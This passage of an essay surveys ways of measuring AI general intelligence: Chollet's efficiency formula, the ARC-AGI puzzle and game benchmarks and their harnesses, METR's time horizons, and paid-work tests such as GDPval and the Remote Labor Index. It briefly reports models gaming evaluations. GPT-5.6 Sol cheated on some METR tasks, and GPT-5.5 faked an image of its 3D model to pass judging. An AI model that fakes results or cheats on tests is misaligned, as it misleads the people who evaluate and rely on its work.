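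A third system, C, has the entire solution built in. Its priors are 1 and its experience is 0, so it scores 0.6, the same as A. Taken literally, the formula gives a bit from the designer the same weight as a bit from training, so on this task a good learner can score the same as a system that was given the solution. The difference appears only on tasks that C's designer didn't foresee, where C never reaches the required skill and scores zero. Chollet's measure therefore needs a scope of tasks that developers couldn't prepare for.

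Nobody can compute *G*, *P* or *E* exactly, because no program can find the shortest solution to every task. We can count the examples a system sees, but we can't count the relevant bits they contain for that system. Somebody has to choose the scope, *θ*, *ω* and the probabilities of the curricula, so these are easy to write down.

### Puzzles in place of the formula

Chollet designed a test to hold the awkward terms roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A puzzle might give three pairs of grids as examples, where the left grid contains several shapes and the right grid contains only the largest of them. The test-taker then gets a new left grid and has to produce the matching right one. In another puzzle, the rule might be that shapes fall as if under gravity.

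The puzzles require only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry, so additional priors shouldn't help. The test limits experience to a few examples, and every puzzle has its own rule, which is meant to keep generalisation difficulty high. But the test doesn't measure priors, experience or generalisation difficulty, and it doesn't count what a system learned before the test began.

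That prior learning turned out to matter a lot. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), Cognizant's laboratory reports that a network with 75 million parameters solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. It learned only from ARC data, and training and answering together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Its training data contained no sentences, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is no evidence that a system can do anything else. The network solved only about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 that takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

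Large models may have had similar practice. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, so the model's training data probably included many ARC puzzles. The foundation believes that this is true of the leading models in general, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can also have a model generate puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions, millions of times. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much practice on similar puzzles contributed to those scores.

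### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

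Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so practising on the public games should help less.

The designers also needed a rule for deciding when two games are too similar to count separately. They ask whether a single program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs 400 lines of code and one 400-line program solves both, they are probably too similar. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, although the answer depends on the programming language and on how well someone writes the programs.

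The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. Every move that affects the game counts as an action, while thinking is free. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system needs *a*, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

The formula printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum. Later levels have more weight, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels:

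| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Did not finish | 0% |

The weighted sum is 1.15 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.9, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 32.7%. A further rule limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so that speed on easy levels can't make up for missing the hard ones. The final score is the average over all games.

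Squaring the ratio sharply lowers the scores of slow solutions. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. ARC Prize also stops a run when a system has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, so a slower solution can't earn the few per cent it would otherwise get. The score therefore combines how much a system can learn with how fast it learns, much as an average test score combines breadth with level of performance.

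### Which people set the standard

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people attempting each game. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means somebody solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains how a similar rule for ARC-AGI-2 lets in some puzzles that most people can't do. If one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that two or more of ten testers will solve it. OpenAI estimates from the official game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline leaves out everyone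 who failed a level.

In *momom2's shortform*, a reader of the paper calls the contrast between people at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", because the metric guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. That is a fair criticism of the contrast, but a weaker objection to comparing AI systems with each other, since all are scored against the same baseline and adding another system doesn't change the other scores.

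The choice of baseline changes the results. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median in April because a single lucky run could otherwise set the standard, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Under the original rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the revised paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%, though the order means very little when scores are this close to zero.

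### From half a per cent to saturation

The scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The early scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization changed its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting the model to leave notes for its next turn, and didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. But a better prompt is unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold rise.

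Astra's other score, 99.9%, comes from the same hidden games with a different harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

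| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. Reasoning effort hardly affects its score in the adapter but makes a large difference in the standard harness, probably because the model there has to work out much of the game again at every move.

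OpenAI had found the same weakness two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness then discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The same model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its 7.8% score was a poor guide to what it could learn with access to its earlier reasoning and moves.

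Neither harness measures the model alone. The standard one keeps nothing between moves except the model's own written notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, and using them for every model allows fair comparisons between companies. But the human testers kept their memories, so the adapter is closer to how people played. However, outsiders can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves, and a comparison between two companies' adapters would mix the quality of their models with the quality of their memory systems. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

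A score should be reported with the harness that produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including the outlet itself in earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

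Harnesses that people build for particular games are a different problem. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after seeing three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's rule for telling the two kinds of harness apart. He excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This is a good rule because researchers who write a strategy by hand have done part of the learning themselves.

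Later models can hardly improve on 99.9%, so only scores with the standard harness still have much room to rise. Scores in the competition on the fully hidden games are much lower, since its systems have to run offline within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 for one of these systems. It also argues that success depends more on perception than on planning. If that is right, ARC-AGI-3 partly measures how well a system reads a grid of numbers. ARC Prize disagrees and points out that Opus 4.6 read the grids well enough to win a game once the Duke harness supplied a strategy, though that shows only that perception wasn't the obstacle in that game.

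### Practice on similar games

The number of actions measures only the experience that a system gains during the game. A system that has practised on a million similar games may need few actions because it has little left to learn, yet *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out this earlier practice, which Chollet's formula would count in the denominator.

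Claude Opus 5 is a possible case, since Anthropic finished developing it after the format had become public. ARC Prize attributes its ARC-AGI-3 result to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with those on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 statistically tied with two other models and improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

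The score is still useful after such training. People also bring years of practice with games and screens, and a system that has learned how puzzle games usually work can use that knowledge in games it has never seen. But we can no longer read the score as efficiency in Chollet's sense, because we don't know how much prior knowledge and practice to divide by. A developer could help by publishing a model's scores with and without training on puzzle games. Outsiders can test the model on unfamiliar games whose format nobody has published, as Ning did.

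### How much of breadth the games cover

Chollet's definition of intelligence allows any scope, but the ARC tests use a small one. ARC-AGI-3 has no language, real-time movement or outside knowledge, and its games always respond to the same action in the same way. ARC Prize designed the games this way so that knowledge wouldn't help. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* defends them as a "lowest common denominator" of the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that real tasks also demand. A system that can't cope with a simple unfamiliar game will probably have trouble with unfamiliar work, but mastering the games doesn't show that a system can learn a trade.

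The results of specialised programs support this caution. In a 2025 preview competition, a small image-processing network won with 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which actions would change the picture and used this to search for a winning sequence. Opus 4.6 got 0.50% on the semi-private games several months later, although it could write, translate and program. The sets of games were different, so we can't compare the figures precisely, but the program with the higher score could do far fewer kinds of task.

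ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that a perfect score proves it. In the adapter, with maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. This fits its definition, since "any skill" includes far more than grid games, and ARC Prize took the same position at the launch, before any model came close to a perfect score.

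The ARC Prize Foundation describes its goal as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and it designs a new test whenever the gap on the old one closes. This helps find weaknesses, but scores on different tests, such as 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30% on ARC-AGI-3, don't share a scale. The series therefore can't show how much more efficiently systems learn now than they did in 2019.

### Speed and limited resources

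Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues, who reject the idea of general intelligence, also want to judge systems by how quickly they adapt. They propose this as a research goal and don't provide a working test. Any such test would have to account for different starting points. If one system goes from 0% to 90% on a new task in ten hours, and another goes from 70% to 90% in two hours, the second finishes sooner largely because of what it already knew. The term for priors in Chollet's formula corrects for this, but nobody can compute it, so a practical test would need tasks on which all systems start near zero.

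Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that solves a problem by trying every possibility with unlimited computing power would not be intelligent in his sense. Michael Timothy Bennett builds on this definition and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist" that would plan its own experiments and decide what is worth exploring. Both ideas include the limits on a learner's time, energy and money, which a count of actions leaves out. But neither specifies a set of tasks, a resource budget and a scoring rule, so we can't yet use them to compare systems.

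ARC Prize recorded what each run cost, so we can roughly compare the money spent on Astra and on human testers. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Astra learned the games with fewer actions than people but cost around twenty times as much, so which is the more efficient learner depends on whether we count actions or money.

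## Human working time and paid work as measuring units

Almost any task can be measured by how long it takes a person, whereas most work has no equivalent of actions in a game. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed using that time to turn AGI from a yes-or-no label into a scale. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

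One reader objected that measuring how long a person takes on a task leaves out the time spent preparing for it. The physicist Ed Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second because he has thought about the subject for years. The same reader expected AI to manage summarising a 10,000-page book long before it could do original research on a new kind of laser sensor, though each task takes a person about a month. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks wouldn't all become possible at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think. Testing that prediction requires timing people on many kinds of task.

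### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. The paper's 170 tasks include picking out the one shell script among four file names, which takes a person three seconds; fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes; and making a trading program run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

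The researchers first timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Because many tasks are variants of one another, they divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as one task and as 16.

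Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β is how much the log odds of success fall each time the length doubles. Task difficulties come from human times, so testing another AI system doesn't change other systems' horizons, whereas it can change their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

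In late 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% has log odds of 1.39, and going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.4. An eight-hour task is another 0.73 doublings longer, which lowers the log odds to −0.30 and the predicted success rate to 43%. The same curve gives predictions for other lengths:

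| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was almost 11 times shorter. Such a shallow curve means that the model also failed at many tasks far below its 50% horizon, and it would count as low generality on the 2021 metric.

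These figures for Opus 4.5 are out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected a further mistake in its calculations.

A system's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer therefore can't tell from the horizon whether GPT-5 will do a particular two-hour job, but could often find out by having it attempt that job several times.

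### Whose hours count

The same work takes different people very different amounts of time. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that took a staff member 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 100 minutes to six hours if a contractor were timed instead. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So METR advises people to read its hours as the time a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project would need.

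Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relies on a small, biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that this is a much bigger problem for the horizons than for their growth rate. If all the human times are off by the typical difference between people, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the times of people who completed a task, and accounting for those who failed raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out.

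Hours have a true zero, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task, but a system with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as able as one with a two-hour horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's corrected curve also predicts the results better than METR's straight line.

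### Measuring systems that can do the longest tasks

To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. It began to run short of these in early 2026. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

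In June, METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored the attempts where the model cheated, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

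METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

The update also included work that a program can't mark. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they are part of AI research, the field that METR's horizons are meant to cover. A model can therefore have a week-long horizon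 on checkable tasks and still fail at other work in the same field.

### Why an hour of one kind of work isn't an hour of another

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Kwa and colleagues distinguish a one-month horizon on such tasks from Ngo's one-month AGI, which would have to cover most cognitive tasks.

METR has also looked at other fields. For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it took nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long their tasks take people. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average in its own suite, and worked out which horizon would produce that score. The best systems of early to mid-2025 compared as follows:

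| Kind of task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and programming | About 50–200 minutes or more |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40–100 times shorter |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon |

Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for programming, but were roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR considers the individual results noisy because it had no human timings for many tasks, but timing errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 40 times or more.

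A time horizon can mislead when longer tasks aren't harder, as the video results show. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on those between 30 minutes and an hour. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long film may depend on only a few scenes, which a person could find by skipping through it. METR therefore reports no horizon when success depends too weakly on length.

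Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. The evidence is against him for software, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates in the 2025 paper. But he has a point about comparisons between fields, because tasks that are slow for people aren't always hard for machines. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand requires 400 single-digit products and might take someone a quarter of an hour, while recognising a friend takes a second. Yet engineers built machines that could multiply long before they built any that could recognise people.

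Averaging over fields doesn't solve this. Suppose a system has a horizon of four hours in programming and four minutes in computer use, with a slope of 0.6 in both. If half the tasks in a test come from each field, its combined horizon is 31 minutes. If nine-tenths are programming tasks, the combined horizon is about 3 hours 10 minutes. Neither number describes what the system can do in either field, and the two separate horizons are more informative about how broad it is.

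Horizons vary even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A line through the two results by task length reaches 50% at a little over two hours, whereas Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks is a working week. Naam concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI relies on estimated human hours and its agents may not be the ones METR tested. Still, the gap is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length,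 such as those without clear feedback.

### Tests built from paid work

One way to get beyond software is to sample the work people are paid to do. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, the total value of what its economy produces. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

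Other professionals then compare the system's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie. The usual score is the share of tasks that the system wins or ties. Snorkel AI, which sells a related dataset, reports on its *GDPval* page that the best system scored about 48% when the benchmark came out in September 2025. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

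The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which together took more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain". Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the system's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

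In the first results, from 2025, the best agent completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 38 (15.8%), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

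Some of this increase came from giving the agents more time and better tools, rather than from better models. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which ranked the models well but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge can notice only by opening the model itself.

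GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, although both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. RLI projects take 29 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but the extra length can't explain the gap. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, two doublings in length would lower 71% only to roughly 42%. The bigger difference is the kind of work involved. GDPval tasks mostly require research and documents, while RLI projects mostly require images, video, sound and 3D models.

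Human time also fails as a measure of difficulty within the RLI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models finished some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. These models failed most projects at every length, so the pattern may change as models improve. For now, the results are good evidence against using one time horizon for all remote work, and they fit ADeLe's finding that a single difficulty rating predicts less than many separate ones.

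### What wages decide and what they leave out

We can use paid work as one way to decide which tasks should count and how much. Governments publish the total wages of each occupation, and we can use these as weights. We then don't have to judge for ourselves whether accounting matters more than translation, because the weights come from what employers pay for each.

Take an invented economy of 100 programmers who earn $150,000 a year, 500 call-centre workers who earn $40,000, and 1,000 people who look after relatives without pay. Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of the programming tasks, 30% of the call-centre tasks and 5% of the care tasks:

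| Weighting | Programming | Call centre | Care | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 43% | 57% | 0% | 51% |
| Each occupation equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 38% |
| Number of people | 6% | 31% | 63% | 17.5% |

The wage-weighted score is a sensible measure of how much paid work the system can do. But it gives unpaid care no weight, however many people do it and however hard it is for a machine.

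Wages can also change while the system's abilities stay the same. If programmers' pay falls by half, the system's wage-weighted score drops from 51% to 44%. The system may have caused the fall in pay by doing programmers' work cheaply. We can keep wage changes from affecting the score by using wages from a fixed year, as statisticians do when they compare prices over time, but the weights will then slowly go out of date.

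The existing tests use economic value mainly to choose their tasks. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, so a plain average of its results gives every occupation the same weight, whatever its wage bill. The RLI's automation rate counts a $50 project as much as a $5,000 one, though it could weight projects by price. Price wouldn't work as a measure of difficulty either. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant correlation between the success of OpenAI's o1 and what the jobs paid.

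Both tests also cover much less than their names suggest. GDPval includes only occupations with a lot of digital work, and the RLI includes only projects that judges can assess by looking or listening. Neither includes physical work, and METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that benchmarks hardly test. The tasks come with complete instructions, and the AI system cannot ask the client questions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect a high score to mean that people will delegate more of their tasks but still plan the work and check the results.

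Even a perfect sample of paid work would count the same skill again in every occupation that uses it, so it would not measure breadth. If half of all occupations involve writing reports, a system that writes excellent reports gets credit in all of them. That suits an employer, because each report saves someone's time, but a count of how many different things the system can do should include report writing only once.
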